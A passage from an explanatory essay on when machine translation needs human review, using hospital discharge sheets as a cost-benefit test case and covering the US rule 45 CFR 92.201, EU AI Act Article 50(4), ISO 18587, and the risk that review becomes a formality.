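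Checking the translation also doesn't prevent some kinds of harm. If a translator pastes a confidential contract into a free translation website, the harm comes from sending the text, and correcting the French afterwards doesn't undo it.

### A test case: leaving hospital

Hospital discharge instructions tell patients which medicines to take at home, what to avoid and when to come back. They are a good test of the rule of thumb because its three criteria lead to different conclusions. The sheet has one main reader, goes out of date within weeks and has no commercial value, so its expected life and value both favour raw machine translation, but its risk clearly does not.

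Suppose the English sheet includes "Do not take ibuprofen with these tablets", and the draft has a 0.2% chance of losing the "not". If that error would cause €20,000 of harm, a check that catches 80% of such errors prevents €32 of harm on average. That figure is the same even if the patient will throw the sheet away next month. The sheet's expected life and value matter only if they change the harm, so a company that weighted the three criteria equally would get the wrong answer.

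Checking only some of the sentences in the sheet wouldn't save much. Checking 40 sentences costs €20, which is less than the harm prevented by checking the ibuprofen sentence alone. Someone would also need medical knowledge to decide which sentences were safe to skip.

Delay is a harder problem. Suppose the patient goes home at five o'clock and the translator isn't available until the next morning. The hospital can give him the unchecked draft, send him home with nothing he can read, or keep him waiting. If he gets the draft and half the possible harm would happen overnight, the morning check still prevents €16 of harm, provided the hospital can reach him. An interpreter could also go through the most important instructions with him by phone before he leaves.

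A hospital could also have its standard sentences translated and checked in advance, like the phrases in the Swiss avalanche bulletin. One careful check of the ibuprofen sentence would then serve thousands of patients. Sentences that doctors write for individual patients would still need a translator.

### The US rule for health care

In the United States, hospitals that receive federal money can't leave this decision to a formula. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201) requires a "qualified human translator" to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

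- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions could easily meet all three conditions, but any one is enough to require review. The conditions about access and accuracy concern harm, while the one about language is a rough guide to the probability of error. A technical description of a new scanner needs review because of its language, even if a mistake would hurt nobody, and a hospital can't avoid the review by showing that its software gave the draft a high score.

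The regulation also limits who can review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a qualified translator has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can translate accurately and impartially with any specialised vocabulary, and follows professional ethics. The definition of qualified bilingual staff covers only spoken help, so a nurse the hospital has approved to speak Spanish with patients doesn't automatically qualify to review a Spanish discharge sheet.

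The regulation requires a reviewer, and a separate paragraph requires language assistance to be "accurate and timely". A hospital that gives a patient a wrong translation could therefore still be in breach after a qualified translator has reviewed it. The requirements for review and timeliness can conflict when the patient is about to leave. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sent health organisations a letter about the rule in December 2024. According to McDermott's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary, HHS expects review of critical documents "as soon as practicable", which seems to leave some room for giving the patient a draft first.

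The translation rule was still in the code on 20 July 2026, although a federal court had struck down other provisions of the 2024 regulation, those on gender identity, in October 2025. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on national origin, which the regulation defines to include a group's linguistic characteristics.

In July 2026, HHS also stopped enforcing a Title VI ban on policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. The trade body LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the change as limited to Title VI. The change therefore didn't repeal the duty to have translations reviewed, though it may be a sign of how actively the department will pursue language complaints.

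### Review in European law and industry standards

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight in Article 14, but the provision closest to translation is Article 50(4), on published text. Since 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or manipulated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest has had to disclose that AI was involved. The provision doesn't require human review, but the organisation can leave out the disclosure if the text, in the Act's words as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility.

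Public interest is a broad category. According to another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, the subjects in the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments. A health authority that publishes an AI-written notice about a vaccine would therefore have to label it or have someone take responsibility for it.

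The exception requires a review process and somebody to hold responsible. Its wording doesn't require the reviewer to have a professional qualification or the text to be correct. Stephenson Harwood reports that, under the guidelines, a cursory check isn't enough and any material change by AI after sign-off cancels the exception. A publisher that runs automatic post-editing after the editor has approved a text may therefore have to send the text back to the editor or add a label.

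Companies can also sign a code of practice on labelling. IRIS's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to having policies for review before publication, and that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

Elis Paemurd, deputy head of the Commission's office in Estonia, told ERR News that "for now" a human must review the Commission's machine translations, especially of legal acts. She described a requirement that could change, and she did not mention the reviewer's qualifications or a standard for the result. The Commission translated more than 100,000 pages into Estonian in a year, and 55 people work on those translations. If they did all the work themselves, each would translate about eight pages per working day, so the workload leaves time for real checking.

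Companies follow ISO 18587, the 2017 standard on post-editing, by choice or because a contract requires it. The decision to post-edit triggers the review, regardless of how risky the text is. Before that, someone checks whether the source text is suitable for machine translation. The standard calls for a professional post-editor and, at the full level, a result comparable to a human translation, though a customer and an agency could disagree about whether a particular text is comparable.

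### Can mandatory review become a formality?

An organization can comply with a duty to have a person review text even if the reviewer catches hardly any of the serious errors. Suppose a hospital gives its translator 400 sentences an hour to review. She has nine seconds for each, which isn't enough to compare a medical sentence with its source, so she reads only the translation, sees nothing odd and signs.

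This can be worse than no review. A nurse who knows that a computer translated the sheet might warn the patient or call an interpreter, but she has less reason to once a translator has signed it. If something goes wrong, the hospital can also blame the translator for an error she had no time to find.

One reply is that this is an argument for better review, and that the law can require it. The Commission tries to do so in its guidelines, which rule out cursory checks. But it is hard to tell afterwards whether a check was cursory or careful. A translator who approves a page without changing anything may have skipped it, or the draft may have been perfect. Time records help a little, since nobody can properly check a long page in five seconds, but a reviewer who takes longer isn't necessarily checking carefully.

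Measuring the catch rate would be more convincing. A hospital could add 50 known errors to its drafts over a few months, count how many the reviewer finds, and remove the rest before any patient sees them. The review is worth having if she finds 40, but it's a formality if she finds only five, whatever the records show. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, because a reviewer who spots every spelling mistake may still miss a missing "not".

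Requiring review of less text could also improve the checking of texts that matter, because someone who has to approve everything will probably read most of it quickly. The US rule partly does this by limiting review to certain texts, although its condition about technical language still makes people review a lot of harmless material.

The reviewer also needs the power to stop a bad text from going out, which the memoir's translator didn't have over the locked sentences.
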